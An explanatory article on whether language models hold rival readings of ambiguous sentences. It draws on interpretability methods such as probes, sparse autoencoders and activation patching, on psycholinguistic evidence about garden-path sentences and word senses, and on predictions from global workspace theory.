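# Rival interpretations of ambiguous input in language models

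## What does it mean for a language model to hold two readings at once?

Ambiguity is common in language. The beginning of a sentence can fit two grammatical structures, a word can have two senses, and a pronoun can have two possible referents. People mostly resolve these ambiguities without noticing them. A language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text, usually continues ambiguous text sensibly too, but it is harder to establish what happens inside the network as it does so. The network might keep several readings, or complete interpretations of the input, available at once. One reading might come to dominate at some point in the network. The losing reading, which later words rule out or which ends up with little influence on the output, might then disappear or leave traces.

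Psycholinguists have disagreed for decades over whether a person keeps one analysis of a sentence in memory or several, as Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) recount in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* The question also bears on global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that describes the brain as many specialised processes working unconsciously and in parallel. Representations compete to enter a shared store of limited capacity, which many of these processes can read, and a representation becomes conscious when it enters. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that some representations in language models have a similar role. If readings competed in a model until one won, that would fit the theory. But any sign of rival readings also has a simpler explanation, because a model has to account for several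 possible continuations to predict the next word well, whether or not it has a workspace.

### Kinds of ambiguity

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, use the structurally ambiguous phrase "After the politician signed the bill" as a test case. "The bill" may be the object of "signed", in which case a comma can follow, or the subject of the main clause, in which case "was" can follow. Each of these analyses is a parse, an assignment of grammatical structure to the words. A different verb can remove the ambiguity. "Rejected" needs an object, which leaves only the parse with the comma, while "arrived" takes no object, which leaves only the parse with "was". Most people who read "signed" expect "the bill" to be its object and stumble at "was". A sentence like this, whose beginning favours one parse and whose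 continuation requires another, is a garden-path sentence. "Was" is its disambiguating word, the first word compatible with only one of the readings.

"Bank" is the standard example of an ambiguous word. It can refer to a financial institution or the side of a river, depending on the sentence around it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

*AMBICOREF* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) gives the sentence "Abby told Brittney that she upset Courtney", in which "she" could be either Abby or Brittney. If "hugged" replaces "upset", "she" is Abby. The difference is a matter of degree, though. Crowd workers asked to name the referent chose the intended person in 68 to 92 percent of judgements on the clear sentences, depending on the sentence type. On the ambiguous versions, most workers either lacked confidence or marked the sentence as ambiguous.

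Later words resolve some ambiguities and leave others open. The garden-path sentence becomes unambiguous at "was", but the sentence about Abby stays ambiguous to the end. So does "The man saw the woman with the telescope", an example from *Trick or Neat* (2025), though knowledge of the world would settle its meaning if it ended with "with the dress" or "with his own eyes" instead. When a later word rules out one reading, researchers can ask what becomes of it in the network. If the sentence stays ambiguous, carrying both readings to the end would be neither a mistake nor a sign of poor comprehension.

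### How a transformer processes a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a position in a sequence. At every position it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. At the start this vector encodes little more than which token stands there. The network then passes it through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a so-called multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to what is already there:

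new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Layers add to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities are the output distribution, the model's prediction of the next token. The intermediate numbers the network computes are its activations.

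In models that generate text, attention draws only on the current position and earlier ones. In "She walked to the bank of the river", the word "river" therefore has no influence on the vector at "bank", which would be the same if the sentence ended with "of England" instead. The model can combine the two words only at "river" and later positions, where attention can reach both.

### Depth and position

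A transformer therefore has two orders that resemble time. One runs through the layers at a single position, and the other runs through the positions from left to right. "Before one reading dominates" can refer to either. In "the river bank", all the evidence is present by the time the model reaches "bank", so any delay in settling the sense is measured in layers. In the garden-path sentence, the model has not yet seen the deciding evidence between "signed" and "was", and no number of layers could supply it. A model could in principle settle on one parse in the middle layers at every position and still switch parses from one word to the next. It could also keep both parses through every layer until it reaches the disambiguating word.

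*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) treats the sequence of layers in a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) as the counterpart of human processing time. On questions with a tempting wrong answer, the models first favoured that answer and switched to the correct one only in later layers. The two answers competed across layers, after the text was complete.

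The two orders also interact. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) hypothesizes that working out what a word means in context is a race between processes that run across the layers. Later tokens draw on an earlier word within a critical window of layers. If the network has not finished interpreting the word by the end of that window, any further refinement comes too late to affect the answer. For example, the sense of "bank" could be clear in the twentieth layer and still be of no use to a later token that took its information from the tenth. Finding the layer at which one reading wins at one position does not show which reading the rest of the network uses.

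### Output, encoding and use

In research on parsing, "parallelism" can mean either the number of computations that a parser runs at once or the number of parses that it keeps, so Timkey and colleagues avoid the word and call the latter "parse multiplicity". Even with this distinction, people who say that a model processes readings in parallel may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

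The weakest claim is that the model assigns probability to continuations of both readings, for instance to a comma and to "was" after "signed the bill". Softmax never yields exactly zero, so each continuation always gets some probability and only the amounts are informative. Even large amounts need not come from two interpretations, since a model might have learned that "was" often follows a noun like "bill" without internally representing a clause boundary. Hanna and Mueller make this point and therefore count a model as considering several readings only if features specific to each are active on the same input.

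That criterion concerns what a model encodes, which can differ from what it outputs. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let a model give answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The score of answer 1 is then −2 or −1, always below 0, so the model always answers 0, but that score still reveals Z exactly. Something similar happens in real models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports trials in which a model had output the wrong candidate, but a simple classifier recovered the right one from the model's final-layer activations with an accuracy of 0.739, which is 37 times the chance level.

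The strongest claim is that both encodings affect the output causally. If so, removing whatever marks "the bill" as an object should lower the probability of the comma, and removing whatever marks it as a subject should lower the probability of "was". Any theory on which readings compete depends on this claim, because an encoding that no later computation uses can't compete with another.

The model may instead hold a single vague representation. For the sentence about Abby, it might encode only that one of two women upset Courtney. In the earliest layers, the vector at "bank" is compatible with both senses because it specifies neither. A measure with a single scale can easily fail to distinguish this from holding two readings. Suppose a classifier gives positive scores to the object reading and negative scores to the subject reading. A vector that contains both signals at equal strength scores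 zero, and so does a vector that contains neither. Two separate detectors, one for each reading, would distinguish these cases because both would respond to the first vector and neither would respond to the second.

Detecting ambiguity in a model's activations would be weak evidence that the model holds both readings. *Trick or Neat* found that simple classifiers can use these activations to reliably distinguish ambiguous from unambiguous sentences, but the classifiers could be picking up some general sign of unclarity even if the model represents neither reading. Hanna and Mueller distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognising it, and a model might also represent both readings without any mechanism that detects that they are incompatible.

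### What the methods can establish

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word in its context. In base 2 it is measured in bits, so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. To isolate the effect of an ambiguity, researchers compare the same word in two versions of a sentence, such as "The girl fed the lamb was upset" and "The girl who was fed the lamb was upset". The difference in surprisal at the second verb phrase measures how much less probable "was" is when the beginning is ambiguous. This is evidence only about the model's output. Timkey and colleagues point out that an ordinary language model learns from words alone and any parses it has are implicit, so its surprisal doesn't show which parses were active. The same value could reflect a weighted average over readings or a single vague expectation.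 The result can also depend on which words are scored. Hanna and Mueller score the readings of their "signed" sentences by the comma and "was", which leaves out "is", "could" and other verbs that would also signal the subject reading, although wider sets of words did not change their results in early trials. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) sums the probabilities of a set of continuations for each reading, which makes the score depend less on any one word.

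A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. They fit it on examples with known answers and test it on new ones. If it succeeds, the property is called decodable, whether or not the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues note that what a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing. It may also be the wrong property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category whose success may depend on the identity of the word. Likewise, a probe for the object reading may have learned which verbs usually take objects, so its output for "signed the bill" would reflect the verb rather than how the model parsed the sentence. A powerful probe may even compute the property itself. Researchers usually guard against these problems by keeping the probe simple and by training a copy on random labels to measure how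 well it can score by fitting noise. If a probe fails, the result is inconclusive, because the information may be there in a form that the probe cannot extract.

Averaging over sentences can also make a model seem undecided when it isn't. If a probe gives the object reading a probability of 0.95 on fifty sentences and 0.05 on fifty others, its mean is 0.5, the same as if every sentence were evenly balanced, though the model has settled firmly on one reading of each. Part of the evidence for parallel readings has this form. Hanna and Mueller report mean activations between 0.27 and 0.41 for features of both readings, and they also average their probe probabilities over sentences. They found more than half of the features for each reading active, which is harder to attribute to averaging. If that share is an average over sentences, a model that activated only one reading's features on each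 sentence could not exceed one half for both. Results for each sentence would still be better evidence, though even a value of 0.5 on a single sentence may reflect the probe's poor fit more than any balance in the model.

Sparse autoencoders let researchers examine a model's activations without deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild those activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a feature, and researchers infer its meaning from the texts that activate it most. In Pythia-70m, a small open model, Hanna and Mueller found a feature that is active where a subordinate clause could end. Activity of that feature at "bill" is associated with the object reading. Because different features can be active together, the method can in principle distinguish two simultaneous readings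 from a single vague one.

These features are imperfect evidence of how a model represents an ambiguous word. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for "bank" in both financial and geographical contexts that may split, in a larger dictionary, into one for investment banks and one for river banks. So whether a researcher sees one vague representation or two senses may depend on the dictionary's size. A general feature can also fail to activate where it should because a more specific one has absorbed part of its direction, so an inactive feature is weak evidence that the model isn't representing the concept. And often fewer than half of the features reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These partly random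 versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.72. A feature with a sensible label may not be a unit the model uses, even when editing it has the expected effect.

Activation patching tests causes directly by copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one of its activations replaced by the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark that later layers use. To study ambiguity, one could copy the vector at "bill" from "After the politician arrived the bill" into a run of "After the politician signed the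 bill" and check whether "was" becomes more likely. The result would hold only for this pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching traces whatever differs between the two prompts. Here, "arrived" and "signed" differ in meaning as well as grammar.

Heimersheim and Nanda also explain that copying an activation into a run that lacks the behaviour tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce it, while disrupting an activation in a run that shows the behaviour tests whether it is necessary. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, disrupting one changes nothing, and some models have backup components that take over when another fails. In one case they cite, the backup restored about 70 percent of the lost effect. So finding no effect does not prove that the model ignores a reading. A positive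 result can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching a chosen direction in activation space can change the output through a dormant direction, which can affect the output but normally has the same value for both prompts.

The most important limit for rival readings is that inserting an encoding of the subject reading shows only that the network can respond to it, not that the encoding was present when the model processed the ambiguous sentence. To show that it was present, researchers have to remove something that was already active and check that the matching continuation becomes less probable. When Hanna and Mueller switched subject features on and object features off at the same time, Pythia-70m reversed its preference, while doing the same to randomly chosen features had no effect. This is good evidence that the features affect the output, but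 because they made both changes at once, it doesn't show how much each reading was contributing before the intervention.

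## What happens to the rejected reading in people, and what do workspace theories predict?

Evidence about rejected readings in people comes from reaction times, answers to questions and brain recordings, because researchers cannot switch a reading on or off in a human brain. Some of this evidence fits global workspace theory well, and the theory yields predictions that researchers can test in language models. These predictions are clearer for the winning reading than for the rejected one.

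### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988. As Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Baars started from the idea that the brain's specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, are largely isolated from one another. Consciousness overcomes this isolation because the brain selects one piece of information for a time and broadcasts it, so that every processor can use it. People can report what they are conscious of because the processors that produce speech also receive the broadcast.

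Dehaene, Naccache and the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that neurons with long-range connections do this by amplifying the selected representation, sustaining it and sharing it across the cortex. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus strong enough to reach awareness, an abrupt surge of activity called ignition spreads over many areas of the brain and sustains itself. A stimulus too weak for awareness causes only a brief, limited wave of activity in specialised circuits. When experimenters repeat one stimulus exactly at the threshold of awareness, the responses can fall into two groups, strong and weak, with few in between. The workspace also has a limited capacity, so attending to one thing can stop a person from noticing another, or delay their awareness of it by hundreds of milliseconds.

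In 2006 Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues distinguished two ways in which information can stay unconscious. Subliminal information is too weak to ignite the workspace even if the person is paying attention. Preconscious information is strong enough, but the person isn't attending to it, often because something else occupies the workspace. It can remain briefly in a local store and become conscious if the person attends to it in time.

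Applying this to ambiguity takes an extra step, because experiments on ignition usually vary the stimulus, such as by making a picture fainter, whereas the two readings of a sentence come from the same clearly perceived words. Dehaene and Naccache also list sentence parsing among the processes that can run automatically and without awareness. The language processors might therefore choose between two parses on their own and pass only the winner to the workspace, in which case the readings would compete, but not for consciousness.

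### Both senses of a spoken word

In 1979 the psychologist David Swinney played people sentences containing ambiguous words, such as one about a man who "found several spiders, roaches, and other bugs". While they listened, a string of letters appeared on a screen, and they had to decide as quickly as possible whether it was a word. People recognise a word faster just after processing a related one, an effect called priming. "Ant" is related to the insect sense of "bugs", and "spy" to the sense of hidden microphones. When the letters appeared right at the end of "bugs", people recognised both "ant" and "spy" faster than unrelated words such as "sew", although the sentence was plainly about insects. When the letters appeared three syllables later, people were faster only for "ant".

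Onifer and Swinney (1981), in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*, explain such results by "exhaustive access". Hearing a word briefly makes all its senses available, whatever the context, and a separate process then uses the context to choose one.

Hogaboam and Perfetti had objected that such experiments used words with two roughly equally common senses. Perhaps each listener retrieved only one sense at first, and about half started with the wrong one and had to try again. Averaged over listeners, both senses would then seem active. On this account, people try the most common sense first and stop as soon as one fits.

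To test it, Onifer and Swinney chose words with one dominant sense, which on average 89 percent of people had named first in a preliminary survey. If listeners stop at the first sense that fits, a sentence that favours the common sense should leave the rare one inactive. It didn't. In an experiment with 40 students, such sentences sped up the recognition of words related to the common sense by 47 milliseconds and of words related to the rare sense by 99. A second experiment, with 64 students and 48 new ambiguous words, added a test 1.5 seconds later:

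| Sense that the sentence favoured | Sense related to the word on screen | Priming at the end of the ambiguous word (ms) | Priming 1.5 seconds later (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 33.9 | 28.8 |
| Common | Rare | 34.3 | −2.7 |
| Rare | Rare | 71.7 | 51.9 |
| Rare | Common | 25.4 | −1.1 |

When the sentence favoured the word's common meaning, the rare meaning was just as active as the common one at the end of the word, but its effect was gone 1.5 seconds later. People may choose between the meanings much faster than that. Simpson tested people 150 milliseconds after the ambiguous word and found no priming of the rare meaning in such sentences. Simpson concluded that people had never retrieved the rare meaning, while Onifer and Swinney argue that they had already retrieved and rejected it. A test at 150 milliseconds can't decide between these explanations because they differ only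 about what happens before then.

### Ambiguous words outside awareness

These experiments show that two senses are reduced to one, but not whether consciousness plays a part. The psychologist Anthony Marcel addressed this question in 1980 with a design that Schvaneveldt and Meyer had already used. In their study, *Lexical ambiguity, semantic context, and visual word recognition* (1976), 48 students saw three words in a row. They recognised "money" faster after "save" and "bank", but not reliably faster after "river" and "bank".

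Marcel showed some people the middle word for half a second. Others saw it for only 10 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that kept them from noticing it, a technique called masking. When people could see "palm", they recognised "wrist" faster if the first word was "hand" but not if it was "tree". When masking hid "palm", they recognised "wrist" faster in both cases. Marcel concluded that people access all the senses of a word unconsciously and without any limit on capacity, that context then determines which sense becomes conscious, and that the mind then inhibits the others.

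This is very close to what workspace theory would predict. It also fits Swinney's results, because Marcel's visible word appeared at least 1.1 seconds before the last word, which left plenty of time to reject a sense. The masked condition is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the last word came 610 or 1,510 milliseconds after the masked one, and a subliminal trace should have faded by then.

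Other psychologists questioned whether the participants in such experiments were really unaware of the masked words. Daniel Holender published a long critique in 1986, and Morton replied in *What do you mean by conscious?* (1986) that it set unrealistic standards of proof. Masked priming has held up fairly well. According to Greenwald, Klinger and Liu (1989), two other groups replicated Marcel's later finding that words people cannot detect still prime related words. This is a weaker claim than that such words prime two senses at once. Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996) used a regression to estimate how much priming would remain if the first word were completely invisible, and found a significant amount for words shown for 17 to 50 milliseconds. Even so, *Testing the attentional boundary conditions of subliminal semantic priming* says the evidence is contradictory on whether people grasp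 the meaning of words without awareness. *Top-down modulation of unconscious 'automatic' processes* accepts that they do but argues that a person's conscious aims can indirectly influence this processing.

If conscious aims and context can influence unconscious processing, masked words might not activate all their senses. Rohaut, Alario and colleagues (2016) tested this in three experiments with French speakers, reported in *Unconscious semantic processing of polysemous words is not automatic*. They showed the masked word for 33 milliseconds and the last word about 100 milliseconds after it, because masked priming usually fades quickly. In the first experiment, with 32 people, masked words had no measurable effect on recognition of the last word, even when all three words fitted together. In the second, with 48 people and weaker masking, they again had no effect overall.

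Rohaut and colleagues did find an effect of context on masked words in a subgroup of their second experiment, the half of the participants who pressed a button with the right hand for "word" and with the left for "not a word". For these participants, a masked ambiguous word primed only the sense that fitted the context. The researchers conclude, contrary to Marcel, that context restricts unconscious processing too.

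Their evidence for this is thin. They had not predicted any effect of the hand, and in the triples that fitted together, the visible first word was also related to the last one, so it could have caused the priming by itself. A third experiment, with 16 people, separated the two influences and found no significant effect of the masked word on reaction times. Recordings of electrical brain activity did show an effect that depended on context, but again only when people used the right hand for "word". People in that experiment could also tell masked words from masked non-words slightly better than chance, so the masking may have been incomplete. The failures to find priming in most participants don't refute Marcel either, because masking strong enough to stop the fitting sense from priming would also stop the other sense.

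Paris Brain Institute's *Unconscious under conscious influence* describes triples such as "bird", "crane", "shipyard", in which a visible "crane" did not help people process "shipyard". The paper infers that people did not analyse the machine sense of "crane" at all. But "shipyard" came half a second after "crane", and on Onifer and Swinney's account, people could have activated the machine sense and rejected it by then.

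### One parse or several?

For grammatical structure, the corresponding dispute is over whether people parse serially or in parallel. Lyn Frazier and Janet Fodor argued in 1978 that people build a single parse and revise it if it fails, so a garden-path sentence is hard because the reader has to build another parse. Edward Gibson (1991) and Daniel Jurafsky (1996) argued that people keep several parses and rank them. Because memory is limited, they drop a parse that takes up too much of it (Gibson) or is much less probable than the best one (Jurafsky). On this view, a garden-path sentence is hard because the parse it requires is ranked low or has already been dropped.

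The serial and parallel views are difficult to tell apart, as Richard Lewis discussed in a 2000 paper on how one might falsify them. Both can explain why "was" takes longer to read after "After the politician signed the bill". A serial parser that repairs its mistakes quickly will, like a parallel parser, handle most ambiguities without noticeable delay. And if a serial parser sometimes chose one parse and sometimes the other, the average over many readers would look like parallel parsing. Hogaboam and Perfetti raised the same problem about word senses. Parallel theories also differ on whether the parser considers several parses at one word and immediately keeps only the best, or carries them along from word to word.

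In *Multipath parsing in the brain*, Franzluebbers, Dunagan and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence that people follow several parses at once during ordinary listening. They used brain scans of 49 English and 35 Chinese speakers who had listened to *The Little Prince*, and built a parser that assigns probabilities to possible parses word by word. From these probabilities they calculated a form of surprisal that reflects only grammatical structure, once with the single best parse and once with the best five.

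A simplified example from the paper shows why the number of parses kept matters. Suppose two parses of a phrase have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. If a parser keeps only the more probable one, the surprisal is −log₂(0.55), or 0.86 bits. If it keeps both, the surprisal is −log₂(1), or zero, because the probabilities add up to 1. Parsers that keep different numbers of parses therefore predict difficulty at different words, and researchers can compare these predictions with brain activity. In every brain region where the fit differed significantly, the five-parse version fitted better. In both languages, these regions included the superior temporal gyrus, an area on the side of the brain involved in processing speech.

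This is some of the best evidence that people keep more than one parse, but it is indirect. The scanner took one image every two seconds, much too slowly to show two parses active at the same moment. The parser also reselected its five best parses at every word, so a parse that had dropped out could return. Franzluebbers and colleagues acknowledge that this has essentially the same effect as backtracking. They also chose the version of the parser that correlated best with the brain data. *The Little Prince* contains few sentences that would seriously mislead a listener, so we can infer little from the result about parses that people consciously adopt and then have to abandon.

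### Misreadings that linger

A parse can have effects even after the reader has abandoned it. Kiel Christianson and colleagues showed this in 2001 with sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib". Readers at first think Anna dressed the baby, but "played" needs a subject, so the baby must have played and Anna must have dressed herself. People mostly answered correctly when asked afterwards whether the baby played in the crib. But many said yes when asked whether Anna dressed the baby, and more often than after unambiguous versions of the sentence.

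A reader who correctly parsed "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" might still reasonably guess that the man was hunting the deer. "Dressed" doesn't allow a similar guess, because without an object it means that Anna dressed herself. The wrong answers are therefore probably left over from the first parse. Readers seem to have revised the sentence to give "played" a subject while still believing that Anna dressed the baby, although no single parse allows both. The question itself may also have revived the rejected reading by stating it, in which case the reading need not have been active all along.

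The hidden-microphone sense of "bugs" stopped priming other words within a second or two, while the misreading about Anna lasted to the end of the sentence and influenced what people reported. One likely reason is that the context never favoured the microphone sense, but the misreading was the leading interpretation for several words, long enough for readers to imagine Anna dressing a baby and remember it.

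### Predictions for a layered network

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the depth of a transformer's layers could play the role that time plays in the human workspace. Consider the word "bank" in a text whose earlier words hardly favour either sense. The theory then suggests five predictions:

1. In early layers, the vector at "bank" contains separate signals for both senses, because unconscious processors work in parallel and nothing forces a choice yet.
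2. Further on, the senses compete. If researchers strengthen one in an early layer, the other becomes weaker in later layers.
3. One sense wins abruptly. Within a few layers its signal becomes strong and the other's becomes weak, even if the evidence was almost balanced.
4. Many later computations can use the winning sense. If researchers replace it with the other one, the model's translation of "bank" changes, and so do its answers to questions about the place.
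5. The losing sense has only local effects. A probe may still detect it, but removing it after the other sense has won makes little difference to what the model reports.

The first prediction is the least distinctive, since most theories of ambiguity allow two candidates at the start. It is also unclear how strong the prediction should be. If Swinney and Marcel are right, both senses should appear in early layers even when the context clearly favours one, but if Rohaut and colleagues are right, the context may suppress the other sense from the beginning. Workspace theory is compatible with both, so the fairest test uses contexts that favour the two senses almost equally.

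The abrupt win in the third prediction most clearly separates ignition from simply weighing evidence. Suppose the probability of the financial sense, given the context, rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a series of sentences. In a network that only weighs the senses, a probability of 0.4 gives a signal of 0.4 for the financial sense, and 0.6 gives 0.6. With ignition, 0.4 might give 0.05 and 0.6 might give 0.95. The average over the series could be the same in both cases, so researchers have to look at individual sentences. They also need many slightly different sentences. They can't repeat one balanced sentence, as they would with a person, because a transformer computes the same activations each time it processes the same text.

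Dehaene and Naccache propose a similar experiment with images of varying contrast. They think ignition in language models has not yet been fully demonstrated, though they mention later analyses in which a model moved quickly to one interpretation of ambiguous evidence.

A model that only needs to predict the next word has good reason not to settle on one reading too early. If A and B are the two readings of a text, the probability of the next word w is

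P(w) = P(A) × P(w given A) + P(B) × P(w given B)

Suppose that in "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" has a probability of 0.8 of being the object of "signed" and 0.2 of being the subject of the next clause. Suppose also that "was" comes next a quarter of the time on the subject reading and never on the object reading. The right probability for "was" is then 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. A model that had settled on the object reading might give it only 0.001, so when "was" came next, its surprisal would be about 10.0 bits instead of 4.3. Averaged over all continuations, this would add about 0.28 bits to the model's loss per prediction, while slightly higher probabilities for other words would subtract only about 0.07. Training to predict text therefore favours keeping both readings in proportion to their probabilities, right up to the output if necessary.

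This test would not be decisive between the two views, because a model could do both. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment on the J-space, a set of representations that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies as ones the model can put into words. While Claude was processing a Spanish passage, researchers replaced the J-space representation of "Spanish" with "French". Claude then answered that the passage was in French but kept writing in Spanish. If routine prediction can bypass the workspace in this way, a model could assign balanced probabilities to a comma and to "was" and still have a single reading in its workspace. Surprisal alone could not rule that out, so researchers would have to compare the model's predictions with its answers to questions about the same sentence.

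Another difficulty is that the J-space may hold more than the human workspace, which in theory can attend to only one representation at a time. The J-space can contain about 25 active concepts, though many of these overlap. Later analyses suggest that it holds one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total, so it may have room for two readings of a short sentence. In that case, finding both readings in the J-space would be evidence against a workspace that admits only one, but not necessarily against a workspace with a larger capacity.

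### How long should the losing reading last?

Workspace theory does not settle what happens to a rejected reading, because it is unclear what kind of unconscious content that reading is. A subliminal reading should fade quickly, while a preconscious one should stay available for a while, so that it can take over if the first reading fails. The rejected sense of "bugs" doesn't fit neatly into either category. At first it primed related words as strongly as the winning sense did in some of Onifer and Swinney's sentences, so it was hardly too weak to become conscious, but it was gone soon afterwards. Marcel's idea that the mind inhibits rejected senses would explain this. *The activation—selection model of meaning* describes experiments that give some support for lasting effects of a choice. People who met the same ambiguous word several times did much worse when the appropriate sense changed,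 for example when they had to decide whether "seal" is related to "walrus" after an earlier trial had required its other sense.

The misreading about Anna was probably conscious before the reader rejected it, but the distinction between subliminal and preconscious content concerns information that has not become conscious. The theory would also need to explain what remains of a reading after it has entered and left the workspace, and that explanation would have to include memory.

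A brain has to keep a representation active or it will decay, whereas in a transformer the vectors at "bill" are unchanged when the model reaches "was". Dehaene and Naccache point out that a model's past tokens remain equally available to it however far back they are. So if a probe finds the object reading at "bill" after the sentence has ruled it out, that does not show that the model is still using the reading. Finding the object reading at positions after "was" would be better evidence, and better still if removing it there changed the model's answers.

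The same approach could help with the dispute between serial and parallel parsing. If a model keeps a subject reading from "bill" onward and uses it to recover at "was", removing that reading at "bill" should make recovery harder. If the model instead builds the subject reading from scratch at "was", removing the earlier one should make little difference, as long as the words themselves remain available.

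## What does surprisal on garden-path sentences show about the readings kept?

Surprisal is the easiest evidence to collect about how a language model handles a garden-path sentence, because it requires only the model's output probabilities. Inferring from those probabilities which readings the model had kept requires further assumptions, and recent experiments have cast doubt on some of them.

### From readings to surprisal

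In symbols, the surprisal of a word w in a context c is −log₂ P(w|c), where the probability is a weighted average over the readings r:

P(w|c) = Σ P(w|r,c) × P(r|c)

P(r|c) is the weight of a reading before the word appears, and P(w|r,c) is the probability of the word if that reading is correct.

In the earlier example, "After the politician signed the bill", suppose the object reading has a weight of 0.9 and the subject reading 0.1 (all numbers here are invented). "Was" has a probability of 0.001 on the object reading, where it is ungrammatical, and 0.3 on the subject reading. Its overall probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309, so its surprisal is about 5.0 bits. A system that had kept only the object reading would give "was" a probability of 0.001, or 10.0 bits. In an unambiguous control sentence, "After the politician signed, the bill", only the subject reading is possible and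 the surprisal is 1.7 bits. The garden-path effect is the surprisal in the ambiguous sentence minus the surprisal in the control, so it is 3.3 bits for the system with both readings and 8.2 bits for the system with one.

"Was" also changes the weights. Each reading's new weight is its share of the total probability of "was". For the object reading, that is 0.0009 / 0.0309, or about 0.03. A system that follows the formula therefore almost abandons its first reading after one word, without a separate process for noticing and repairing a mistake.

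In this example, nearly all the probability of "was" comes from the subject reading, so the garden-path effect is close to −log₂ of that reading's earlier weight, or −log₂(0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits. If the same were true of other sentences, an effect of 4 bits would mean that the model had given the correct reading a weight of about 1/16.

But a system without any readings could produce the same numbers. Suppose a program has no grammar and only counts which words follow phrases like "signed the bill". If "was" came next in 309 of 10,000 cases, its surprisal would also be 5.0 bits. The program could keep a separate count for phrases with a comma to match the control sentence. A system that has lost the correct reading could also produce a small effect if it gives "was" a fairly high probability on the wrong one. With a probability of 0.03 on the object reading alone, the surprisal of "was" would be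 5.1 bits, almost the same as for the system that kept both readings.

### Three constructions and 2,000 readers

Most of this research uses three kinds of garden-path sentence. Each is named after its two possible structures, with the one readers usually prefer first. The examples and reading times below come from *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024). Adding the words or comma in parentheses removes the ambiguity.

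| Construction | Example | First reading | Correct reading | Extra reading time at "relatively" (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb / reduced relative (MV/RR) | The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl gave the lamb food | Someone gave the girl lamb to eat | 202 |
| Noun phrase / sentence (NP/S) | The girl found (that) the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl found a lamb | The girl found out something about the lamb | 64 |
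| Noun phrase / zero (NP/Z) | When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl attacked the lamb | "Attacked" has no object | 150 |

"After the politician signed the bill was" is an NP/Z sentence. In all three examples, "remained" is the disambiguating word, but the delay is usually longest at the next word.

Huang and colleagues collected these times from 2,000 people, who pressed a key to reveal each word of a sentence. The sentences came in 24 sets with closely matched wording, to allow a fair comparison between constructions. The participants also read 40 ordinary sentences, which the researchers used to estimate how much each extra bit of surprisal adds to a word's reading time. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, reading time rises in proportion to surprisal. If surprisal fully explains difficulty, the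 rate from ordinary sentences should also hold for garden-path sentences.

Surprisal predicts much less slowdown on garden-path sentences than readers show. In main verb/reduced relative (MV/RR) sentences, people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read the disambiguating word and the two words after it than they did in the control sentences. Those words had about 4 bits more surprisal in GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, this predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) had already found, with fewer participants and an older type of network, that surprisal predicts garden-path effects but greatly underestimates them and mispredicts the relative difficulty of the constructions.

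One possible reason is that ordinary surprisal combines the unexpectedness of a structure with that of a particular word. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen, 2022) isolated the unexpectedness of a word's grammatical role. This measure was higher in ambiguous sentences only from the disambiguating word onwards, as it should be if it reflects the ambiguity. But it also underestimates the difficulty people have.

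Huang and colleagues also tested sentences with grammatical errors, such as "the doctors stops working", which delayed readers by 57 milliseconds. That is much less than the delay in MV/RR or NP/Z sentences, even though no reading makes the erroneous sentence grammatical. So people probably do more at "remained" than register that a word doesn't fit. But even with the extra time, they often didn't reach the correct reading. They correctly answered only 44 percent of the questions about MV/RR sentences, such as whether the girl fed the lamb.

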